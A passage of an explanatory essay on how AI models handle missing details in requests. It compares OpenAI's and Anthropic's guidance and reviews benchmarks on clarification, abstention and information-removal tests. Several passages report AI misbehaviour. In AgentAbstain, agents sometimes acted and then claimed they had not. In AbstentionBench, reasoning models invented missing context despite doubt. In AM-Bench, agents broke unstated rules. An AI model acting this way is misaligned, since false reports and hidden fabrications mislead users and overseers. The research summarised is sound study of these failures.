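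In a new passage, OpenAI says the model should help users think through what they might want on reflection, but shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made", in the words Mowshowitz quotes. In the clinic example, this would mean that the model shouldn't name someone to approve disposal as if the manager had chosen them, even if it could predict her choice perfectly. OpenAI's own example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email, so applying the passage to drafting is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one.

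The new version also covers gaps that a model could fill from memory. In Cornelißen's summary of the section on context (*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), the model should keep what the user said apart from what it has inferred, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a standing preference. In unclear, sensitive or costly cases, it should disclose its assumption or ask. The example is an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed.

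Suppose the clinic manager mentioned in a chat last July that a nurse called Dana was covering for her that week. A model with access to that chat can make a much better guess about who the deputy is than one without it, but covering for a week doesn't make Dana the permanent deputy. Under these rules, the model could suggest Dana but should say where the name came from.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

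Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explained reasons than on ranked rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution has no separate rule about missing details, but several passages deal with them.

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the argument changed, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the person's deeper goal and the standards they would take for granted, such as staying in the programming language they are already using.

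Claude is supposed to use these to find the most plausible interpretation. Anthropic warns it against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask for clarification when the ambiguity is genuine. The constitution gives no threshold for "genuine", so whether Claude asks depends largely on whether it notices that a request has more than one reading. The clinic manager's request reads clearly, so Claude might not ask about it.

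Anthropic accepts that stopping to wait for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, and asks Claude to look for ways around this, such as finding a way to ask someone the question while continuing with other work, or making a choice that is clear and reversible. Mistakes can spread further when nobody is watching each step, so Claude should be more willing to stop before a potentially destructive action, when waiting for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

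The constitution's standards for a conscientious professional include being honest about what they did and didn't do and how confident they are in it, and working carefully even if nobody will check. Neither standard mentions invented values, but a professional who made up the 30 minutes and handed over the procedure without saying so would have trouble meeting the first.

### How far the two agree

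OpenAI and Anthropic want nearly the same thing on most requests. The model should look past the literal wording, make a sensible guess about ordinary preferences, and ask only when the answer matters. Both companies want more caution before a step that is hard to undo, and suggest making the step easier to undo as an alternative to asking.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they reach their recommendations than in the recommendations themselves. OpenAI explicitly advises models, as a general rule, to state the assumptions behind a guess. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its advice to make choices clear during long autonomous tasks, together with its general demand for honesty. When a request in an ordinary chat is truly ambiguous, Anthropic's wording favours asking slightly more, while OpenAI would often have the model answer and ask in the same reply. OpenAI's levels of authority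 also make it easier to work out which instruction takes priority when a developer has discouraged questions, whereas Claude relies more on its judgement of what the developer was trying to achieve.

Neither company distinguishes gaps by who has the answer, so a model can follow both documents and still treat the deputy's missing name the same way as the missing rule on disposal. OpenAI's 2026 passage on predicted decisions comes closest to making this distinction.

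### Applying the rules to a draft

None of the provisions described above mentions placeholders, so how they apply to a drafted procedure has to be inferred. Both companies ask for the most caution over actions the model itself takes. Drafting a procedure in a chat window spends no money and deletes no files, and the manager can change any word of the draft. On a narrow reading, then, drafting is a low-risk task, and the model should fill the gaps with reasonable values, state its assumptions, and continue.

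The harm comes later, when the manager adopts the text. That step is the closest to deleting the emails or booking the flights, but the model usually isn't involved by then. It can't pause before adoption, as it would before a destructive action, because it can't detect when adoption happens. To have any effect, the caution has to be in the draft already. An assumption stated only in the chat would satisfy the wording of OpenAI's rule, but the nurse would never see it.

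The answer also depends on how the model delivers the draft. Suppose the clinic uses an agent that can publish straight to the staff handbook. Publishing modifies an external document, which OpenAI lists as a side effect, and staff may act on the new text within the hour. Both documents would then support stopping to confirm the deputy before publishing, even though the procedure is worded exactly as in the chat version. An agent that saves an unpublished draft and lists its open points for the manager would fit Anthropic's advice about clear and reversible choices.

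Anthropic's rule that Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally gives a similar result. If the request named only the manager, writing just "call the manager" would be too literal, since anyone asking for an emergency procedure wants it to work when the manager is away. Inventing a chain of three people with time limits would be too liberal. Adding a line for a deputy, with the name left blank, avoids both mistakes. A cautious assumption would sometimes work as well, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it prefers that or the blank.

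A developer who reads "provide a robust answer or a safe guess if it can" might fairly object that a draft with four blanks fails to help, and many users would agree. OpenAI's bias against trivial questions exists because assistants that ask about everything annoy people. The objection is strong for the logbook and the layout but weaker for the deputy. A wrong name could send a nurse to someone who can't help, so a guess there would not meet OpenAI's own condition that it be safe.

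### Measuring compliance

Researchers have started to measure how closely models follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) automatically audits models against developers' published rules. It splits each company's document into separate statements about behaviour, uses a model to write prompts that target each statement and adapt as the test goes on, and uses language models to judge the replies. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke OpenAI's rule to be "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement.

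The central idea of the *SpecEval* audit is that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own rules when another of the company's models is the judge. The audit covered 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, and it found inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20 percent between providers. *SpecEval* appeared in September 2025, so its OpenAI rules predate the October 2025 version.

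OpenAI released its own test in March 2026, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply from 1 to 7, and OpenAI converts the median of five gradings into a pass or a fail. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The test can't cover anything OpenAI added in August or October 2026, such as the passage on predicted decisions, because it was released earlier.

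Neither overall score is a good measure of how a model handles gaps. If a test gives 100 rules equal weight, a model that breaks the one on clarifying questions every time could still score 99%. A pass or fail mark also hides differences between responses. If a grader accepts any sensible way of handling an unclear request, a stated assumption and a well-placed blank both pass, although they have different consequences once the procedure is in a handbook.

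The choice of grader matters more for gaps than for most rules. Taking the median of five gradings evens out random disagreement, but it doesn't help if the grader misses the same problem all five times. A grader can spot an unrealistic guarantee by reading the draft alone, but it has to compare the draft with the request line by line to notice that a deputy is missing or that the model supplied the senior nurse's name. A model that didn't notice the gap while drafting may not notice it while grading either. An information-removal test avoids part of this problem because the researcher deleted the detail and can tell the grader what to look for.

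Anthropic has also published data on how often Claude stops to ask for clarification during real coding work, which is closer to evidence of behaviour than anything in the constitution. A company could test drafting fairly easily by taking twenty finished procedures, deleting the deputy's name from the request for each, and having the model draft them again. It could then count how often the model invents a name, marks the gap or leaves it blank.

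## Tests of whether models notice missing information and say so

If a model writes "call the senior nurse" into the refrigerator procedure without comment, it may have missed that the manager named no deputy, or it may have noticed the gap and filled it anyway. The draft is the same either way. The difference matters because an instruction to flag every guess could help a model that notices gaps without mentioning them, but would do little for one that misses them. To tell the two apart, researchers compare how a model handles an incomplete request with how it judges that request when asked about it.

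### Models that spot an ambiguity and answer anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) made this comparison with 1,000 items from AmbigQA, a public set of general-knowledge questions. Annotators had found several readings for 575 of them and only one for the other 425. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

Su and Cardie asked ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, and eight of them recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models were asked the same questions directly, between 0.2% and 4.9% of the replies included a clarifying question.

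The gap is real, but these figures probably exaggerate it. GPT-4o scored highest on ambiguous questions, at 80%, partly because it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. GPT-4 recognised 94% of the clear questions but only 15% of the ambiguous ones. The labels also count a sensible reply that names all three actresses, with the years, as a plain answer because it contains no question, although under OpenAI's rules such a reply would often be better than a question. The results show that models seldom asked for clarification, but they are weaker evidence that models failed to mention the ambiguity.

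The models rarely asked for clarification, and they were no more likely to ask when a question was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones.

Su and Cardie then supplied Wikipedia passages with each question. The models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o also became worse at recognising ambiguity, dropping from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suspect the passages act as a cue that the question has an answer. If the same happens in drafting, a manager who attaches last year's handbook may get fewer questions about the deputy, even if the handbook doesn't name one.

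All ten models are old by late 2026. They range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and include two Claude 3.5 models and two small Qwen2.5 models, though one appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models instead of Claude 3.5.

A model's verdict on a question is only indirect evidence of what it registers while answering. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the internal activity of open models. They used maths and code prompts that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Before a model wrote its first word, a single direction in its internal activity separated impossible prompts from possible ones, with an average score of 0.939 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often answered the impossible prompts anyway. When Du and Hu pushed the activity along that direction, the models became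 more likely to point out the problem, so the signal can affect behaviour. The direction was almost unrelated to the one associated with refusing harmful requests.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in models trained to reason step by step. But an undefined cotangent, unlike a procedure without a deputy, breaks a rule of mathematics, so a model could have a strong signal for the first and none for the second.

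### Research reports built on incomplete questions

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) present UNDERSPEC-DR, a test of deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations.

To find out what people leave out of their questions, the study collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an open agent, DR Tulu. When an answer was disappointing, the researcher rewrote the question. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first attempts, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked the right technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Some lacked more than one. The sample covers only three people and only questions that went badly the first time, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people's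 questions are incomplete.

The team then removed the same kinds of detail from complete questions in three existing test sets to make 1,922 incomplete versions. Three agents wrote the reports: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well each report covered what the complete question asked for.

On the largest set, Tongyi DeepResearch's coverage fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the scope was missing, and to 0.33 when all three kinds of detail were missing. Across the agents and test sets, removing all three reduced scores by 26% to 65%. Missing preferences usually lowered scores less than a missing scope or term.

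Vaguer questions hardly affected how often cited documents supported the claims they accompanied. With everything removed, the share that did so went from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu and from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant.

One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's report was mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal that the report had shifted to a different question. Other omissions were harmless. For example, a report on methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema still got a perfect score when the question left out the severity, because it discussed severe cases anyway.

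The agents' searches suggest how they filled the gaps. When questions were vaguer, a smaller share of the search terms came from the question, and a larger share appeared in none of the question, earlier searches or documents found so far. Wen and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on what the agents had learned in training. That's plausible, though part of the shift may occur because a question with details removed has fewer words to reuse. The agents also switched between subtopics more often. They found more new documents but didn't make more use of them in later searches.

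Wen and colleagues sorted the runs by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing. These are the ranges across the three test sets for questions with everything removed:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |
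| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |

GPT-5.4 asked most often, but it asked in fewer than 2% of runs when only the scope was missing, the case closer to the clinic's request. DR Tulu's near-zero figures are somewhat less informative because it doesn't support follow-up messages, so a user couldn't have answered a question. The last column covers both missing a gap and noticing one without writing about it, because Wen and colleagues could label only what appeared in an agent's written reasoning and report.

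### Why stated assumptions went with worse reports

In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it showed no sign of noticing the missing information. This result alone doesn't show that agents should leave their assumptions unstated.

But the agents themselves chose whether to state assumptions, and they probably did so mainly when the question was hard to interpret, which is close to the explanation Wen and colleagues offer. In one case, the researchers replaced the name of a fungus that traps worms with "a fungus". DR Tulu's report explained that it was reading "trapping nets" in two ways, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. An agent has good reason to state its interpretation there, but little reason to do so in the methotrexate case. The fungus report would probably have scored badly even without the explanation.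 Isolating the effect of stating assumptions would require running the same agent on the same questions with and without an instruction to state them.

Stating an assumption is useful mainly because a reader can catch a wrong guess, and the scores don't measure this benefit either. In UNDERSPEC-DR, nobody reads the assumption and sends the agent back to try again, so a wrong guess that the agent states scores no better than one it hides.

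### Noticing that something is missing, but not what

A model may also realise that a request is incomplete but miss most of the gaps. The clinic's request has three, and a model may ask about the deputy but not the other two gaps.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tests this with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Each problem leaves out facts that the model can ask for. A set of these facts is "sufficient" if knowing them leaves only one possible answer, whatever their values are. The smallest sufficient set contains k facts.

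In an example from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a patient has arm pain. The model asks where it hurts most (the hand), whether the fingers change colour in the cold (no), and whether they click when they bend (yes), then concludes that the patient has trigger finger. A model that stopped after the first answer might have guessed the same, and a test that checks only the diagnosis would give both models the same score.

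Models guess correctly without the missing information often enough to distort results. The researchers gave a mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, only the opening information from an older set of medical cases and made it choose an answer without asking questions. It was right 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% when it had all the information. MT-InfoSeek therefore measures "final sufficiency", meaning whether the facts the model collected leave only one possible answer. It also repeats the same opening with different hidden answers, so a model can't do well by always guessing the most likely one.

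In the logic problems, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one in only 0.6% of cases. But when two or more facts were missing, they correctly counted the missing facts less than half the time, and with two missing they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. No model picked exactly the right pair of facts in more than 40% of cases, and telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. Models that found a useful question on the second try ended up with enough information nearly as often as those whose first question was useful.

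These logic problems are easier than the clinic manager's request in one respect, because they list every fact the model can ask about, while the request doesn't mention a deputy.

*IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which is closer to drafting, uses descriptions of research ideas that leave out a decision someone would need before carrying them out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right overall label to 67.5% of the real-world descriptions, but only 1.5% of its verdicts were both correct and fully grounded. In a second task, it found the gap that the benchmark had marked in 16.0% of cases, a neighbouring one in 17.8%, and a different one in the rest. Research plans usually have more than one gap, so some of the others may be genuine, and the 16.0% may understate the model's performance. Once the researchers had pointed out the gap, the model imposed an unsupported assumption in only 4.3% of cases, which suggests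 that this model finds it harder to identify gaps than to handle them.

### Missing facts in legal questions

Legal advice makes a good test because clients often don't know which facts matter. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) has 58 complete legal questions and 144 incomplete variants, covering six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. Practising attorneys annotated them. The benchmark sorts missing elements into eight categories and three structures: switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. Going by the names, a switch determines which of several rules applies, a gating fact determines whether a rule applies at all, and a claim fails without a fatal prerequisite. The clinic's country resembles a switch, since it determines whether CDC's or NHS England's guidance applies.

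None of the ten leading models scored above 0.46 on finding the missing elements. The score is F2, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that really were missing) with recall R (the share of missing items the model flagged):

F2 = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

F2 gives recall more weight than precision. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continued training of large models, uses the same score in a similar legal test. In its example, a goat has injured two farmhands, and the question omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat. A model that flags both facts plus three that don't matter has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, for an F2 of 0.77. One that flags only the owner gets 0.56. F2 therefore penalizes over-asking only lightly, but the models in *InsufficiencyBench* still did badly, with a median recall of 0.44.

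The complete questions show whether a model simply flags everything. *InsufficiencyBench* reports that no model both handled the incomplete questions properly and answered the complete ones directly. Models either hedged on every question or made up the missing facts without saying so. *Thomson*'s test has only incomplete questions, so it can't show whether a model would flag complete ones too.

*LexPilot* (2026) tested three models on consultations about Chinese civil law. The models explicitly told laypeople about missing details in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases and went straight to predicting the verdict in 34.4% to 41.3%.

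Someone who reads only a model's finished document can easily miss that the model asked poor questions. In *DLawBench* (2026), models interview a client and then write a legal memo. The memos by GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, covered 77% of the relevant facts, but the model scored only 0.36 out of 1 for asking the follow-up and verification questions the case called for.

### Tests of when to hold back

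Another group of tests measures whether a model withholds a definite answer when it should, which researchers call abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one question, a vet has prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.

Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. They often invented the missing context and gave a firm answer even when they had expressed doubt in their written reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues counted caveats and partial answers as abstention, so a model didn't have to refuse outright to be counted as abstaining. The results are dated, since the models included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, but they were an early sign that better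 reasoning doesn't automatically make a model better at saying what information it lacks.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 263 pairs of tasks involving software tools. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change. A model that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. When the change was a missing parameter, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 69% of pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash did worst, with 34%. Across all kinds of change, the 17 models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed, but correctly refused or asked for clarification on only 59% of the others.

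Liu and colleagues found little sign of the extra caution that OpenAI and Anthropic want before steps that are hard to undo. Models held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only involved getting information.

In 17.8% of the cases where an agent should have held back, it did so but didn't explain why to the user. In 2.6% of cases, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't.

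An agent that voices a doubt and acts anyway fails this test. The rule makes sense for a bank transfer, which may be hard to reverse, but it would be too strict for a draft if the agent states its assumption and the manager can still make changes.

### What the newest models do

Results for models from the second half of 2026 are more mixed. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities and habits. Users left out the most on tasks that ask for information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

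Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% concerned something the user had omitted and so could have filled a gap. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, though some of these may be reasonable confirmations, because some users had asked to review an action first. The rest were unrelated to any requirement.

Coding assistants differ even more from one another. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), which tests them on long projects with changing requirements, most models asked for input on fewer than 20% of turns, while Claude Opus 5 asked on 66%. Most of its questions were relevant to the main task (55% of turns). GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes proceeded without asking even when instructed to ask.

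The very low rates in Su and Cardie's experiment therefore no longer describe every model. Getting models to ask about the right thing looks like the harder problem, since they asked off-target questions in *PersonaCUABench* and identified the wrong gaps in *IdeaAMBIG*.

### People guess too

People don't ask about everything, so it would be unfair to expect models to. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a Minecraft building game. One player, the architect, can see the target structure but can't place blocks, and tells a second player, the builder, what to do.

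Builders hardly ever asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. After an instruction about "the previous one", for instance, one builder picked a block and carried on. When the architect replied "not the one you just placed", the builder fixed it and then asked "like that?"

The builders did ask when an instruction left out something they needed. When an architect asked for extra blocks to form a T, the builder replied "what color blocks?" So people in this game tended to guess at ambiguities and ask about gaps. The models were more likely than people to ask about ambiguities and less likely to ask about missing details of the task. Llama 3.3, for example, asked about 5 of 16 phrases with an unclear reference to objects in the game, while the human builders asked about none. These were small or older models, and the prompt told them to include a question if the instruction might be unclear,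 so the experiment doesn't show what they would do without that instruction.

Madge and colleagues describe much of the vagueness as an efficient way to talk. The builders could guess without much risk because the architect was watching and could correct them within seconds, which the manager can't do for a nurse at night.

### What changes when the output is a procedure

None of these experiments asked a model to write rules for other people to follow, and the difference matters in several ways.

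Most of the tests remove a detail from a complete request or hide a known answer. This works for testing whether a model notices a missing fact, such as the deputy's name, but not a decision that no one has made yet, such as who may approve disposal. A model could learn to find every deleted fact and still guess at such a decision as if it were a fact.

The scoring also leaves out placeholders. Su and Cardie's labels would count a procedure with a marked blank for the deputy as a plain answer. Wen and colleagues' three groups have no obvious place for such a procedure, and Liu and colleagues score an agent only on whether it acts or holds back.

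Models might do better or worse at drafting than these results suggest. They might do better because they have been trained on many form letters and contract templates with marked blanks, whereas answers to trivia questions don't leave blanks. But a procedure may need dozens of details, and a model that underestimates the number of gaps when there are only two could miss many of them.

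## Tests of how guessing and asking change the result of a task

A model that misses a gap may still guess right. To measure how much a missing detail matters, researchers use tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. They compare how often a model succeeds with and without the detail, and usually also let it ask for the detail. These studies measure some of the quantities I made up for the clinic, though mostly for coding and office tasks.

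### How an information-removal test works

One of the tasks in *LHAW* is to make a formatted copy of a spreadsheet, with sky-blue header cells (colour code #87CEEB) and horizontally centred values. To make an incomplete version, a language model first picks out the details that could be removed. It rates each one as 0, 0.5 or 1 on how much damage a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability):

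priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file gets a guessability of 0, because somebody has to tell the agent what it is. An input file's name gets 0.5, because the agent may find it by listing the folder's contents. This is close to the difference between a fact the requester has to supply and a detail the agent can look up.

In the spreadsheet task, the model deletes the colour and alignment from the request. The request still tells the agent to change the background of the header cells, but an agent that guesses the wrong colour, such as pink, will fail the check.

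Agents then attempt the task with the complete request, with the incomplete one, and with the incomplete one plus a tool for asking questions. A simulated user with the original request answers questions about the deleted details and tells the agent to use its own judgement on everything else.

If F is the success rate with the full request, M the rate with the detail missing, and Q the rate when the agent can ask, then:

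share of the loss recovered = (Q − M) / (F − M)

On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 got 100% right at least once in three tries with full instructions (F), 47% with details missing (M) and 78% when it could ask about the missing details (Q). Asking therefore recovered about 58% of the loss. The set included only tasks that Opus and two other models could already solve, so a high score with full instructions was expected.

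### Harmless gaps and fatal ones

Repeated trials also show which details the agent needs. *LHAW* sorts each incomplete request by how several attempts at it end:

- If every attempt fails, the gap is outcome-critical.
- If at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts end differently, the gap is divergent.
- If all the attempts succeed in the same way, the gap is benign.

Sometimes every attempt fails in the same way because the deletion has created a different task. Deleting the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a complete request to find all users. The researchers use a model as a judge to find such cases, then discard them.

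In the clinic's procedure, the deputy's phone number would be outcome-critical, and the temperature range would probably be benign. If the manager forgot to mention the clinic's 30-minute limit, that gap might be divergent, since a model could write 30 minutes in one draft and an hour in the next.

The final set has 285 incomplete requests from three existing benchmarks. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, two models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) and two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Flash), though Opus didn't do the code repairs. These are the average success rates:

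| Tasks | Full request | Detail missing | Detail missing, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Repairing code (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Agents' performance fell least on code, perhaps because they can work out a lot by reading the rest of the program. Part of the difference comes from the tasks themselves, since half of the gaps in the tool tasks were outcome-critical, compared with only 31% in the code repairs. A drafting model with the clinic's whole handbook may be closer to the coding case than one with only the manager's message.

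Almost all the benefit of asking came on outcome-critical gaps. On the tool tasks, Opus's success rate rose from 14% to 70% on outcome-critical gaps when it could ask, from 73% to 77% on divergent ones, and from 90% to 100% on benign ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% on benign gaps, but that is a difference of only two tasks out of twenty. Opus's 14% is low partly by definition, because gaps are classed as outcome-critical when they lead to failure.

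The models varied widely in how much they asked. On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts and Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73%, with fewer questions each time, yet both gained 32 percentage points. On the code repairs, Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. It asked 266 questions across 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Its average score for partial progress was 39.3% without questions. The score rose by 25.6 points with the first user and by 16.7 with the second, so the model kept about two thirds of the benefit with less than half as many questions. It cut back most where asking mattered least, which suggests that it could distinguish to some extent which gaps were important.

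Vague wording lowered success rates more than leaving the detail out. When the researchers replaced details with phrases such as "the file", Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19.2% of the office tasks, compared with 29.6% when they deleted the details. They suggest that agents make confident wrong assumptions about a vague phrase but notice a deletion more easily. If the same is true of drafting, a manager who writes "call the appropriate person" may get a worse procedure than one who doesn't mention the call.

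### Missing goals, context and rules

*AM-Bench* covers newer models and looks more closely at what kind of information is missing. It has 48 tasks, such as writing a sales report or setting permissions on a folder, each with six incomplete versions in which the goal, the context or the rules are either missing or ambiguous. Five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3) each ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. Each model attempted every complete and incomplete version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

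A run counts as a success only if the agent finishes the task and obeys every rule in the complete request, including any the researchers removed.

| Version of the request | Finished | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
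| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the request left out the goal. One such request gives the location of a file and some rules about it but no task. Even so, agents asked questions in fewer than a third of these runs.

When rules were missing, by contrast, agents finished as often as they did with the complete request, but every finished run broke a rule, and the agents almost never asked. This pattern is more worrying for drafting because the omission can go unnoticed. If the manager forgets to mention that the clinic doesn't let staff store vaccines in the pharmacy next door, a model could write a procedure that tells staff to store them there, and nothing in the draft would look incomplete.

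However, the 0% is better evidence that agents can't follow a rule they don't know about than that they were careless. In a task about scheduling a meeting, the complete request forbids them to open certain protected files. The version without the rule tells them to use any validation material "that appears useful", and the researchers also removed the warnings from the tool descriptions. An agent that opened the files was doing roughly what the request suggested.

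The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. If a run included a question, the researchers replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete request:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate with the complete request. If agents had asked in every run, each row would show 76.5%. The estimates are far lower mainly because agents rarely asked. They are calculated as if one question recovers all the missing information, which is generous.

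How often a model asked depended heavily on the harness. Across the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in an average of 47.3% of runs with the NullClaw harness and 3.0% with OpenClaw. A clinic could therefore get quite different drafts from two products built on the same model.

### How much questions help with code

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real reports of problems in Python software. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a vague summary. Coding agents then worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. In the last case, the agents were told that the user had undisclosed details and that they should ask for them.

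All six models did significantly better when they asked questions than when they had only the summary, by as much as 74% in relative terms, but none did as well as with the full report. When they asked questions, Qwen 3 Coder solved 46% of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4 41.8%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 39.6% and Claude Haiku 3.5 26.8%.

When they had to ask for missing information, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of the success rate they had with the full report, compared with 61% for Sonnet 4, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures imply that Sonnet 4 solved about 69% of the problems with the full report and Sonnet 3.5 about 50%. Sonnet 4 was therefore about 19 points better with the full report, but only about two points better when it had to ask.

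A model can also get useful answers and fail to use them well. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per problem on average and got more information than any other model. But when the user told it which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway. It solved 40.2% of those problems, compared with 47.6% of the ones where it hadn't asked about files. The Claude Sonnet models tended to look through the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there.

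In a separate experiment, the agents received a mix of full reports and summaries and could choose whether to ask questions. Sonnet 4 did best, correctly deciding whether to ask in 89% of cases when the prompt strongly encouraged questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt said, so its accuracy was 50%.

The summaries were unusually vague. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real reports that people had judged incomplete contained more error messages and code snippets than the summaries did. Asking questions may therefore help less on ordinary incomplete reports than on these summaries.

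An agent may do better if detecting missing information is separated from writing the code. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested this on a similar set of incomplete coding problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, their system solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent, and came closer to the results of agents with full instructions. It asked few questions on simple problems and more on complicated ones.

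*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method still often misses necessary questions. Its own approach generates many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones, with a limit of five. On the ClarifyCodeBench benchmark, this approach best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones for all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A drafting tool could use a similar filter and ask the manager only questions whose answers would change what staff do.

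### Defaults are often right but unstable

Models don't need to ask about everything, because they meet many requirements without being told. Yang and colleagues found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default, counting a requirement as met only if at least 98% of the outputs satisfied it. For requirements about format, such as starting with a short summary, the figure was 70.7%, so a clinic manager would have good reason to be annoyed at having to confirm headings and numbering. Models would also have met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts if those requirements had been left out.

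Stating every requirement can also hurt performance. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, performance fell by up to 19%, because the models had trouble following so many at once and some requirements conflicted. When the researchers tested which requirements needed stating and left out the rest, accuracy was 4.8% higher on average than with everything stated, and the prompts were 43% shorter.

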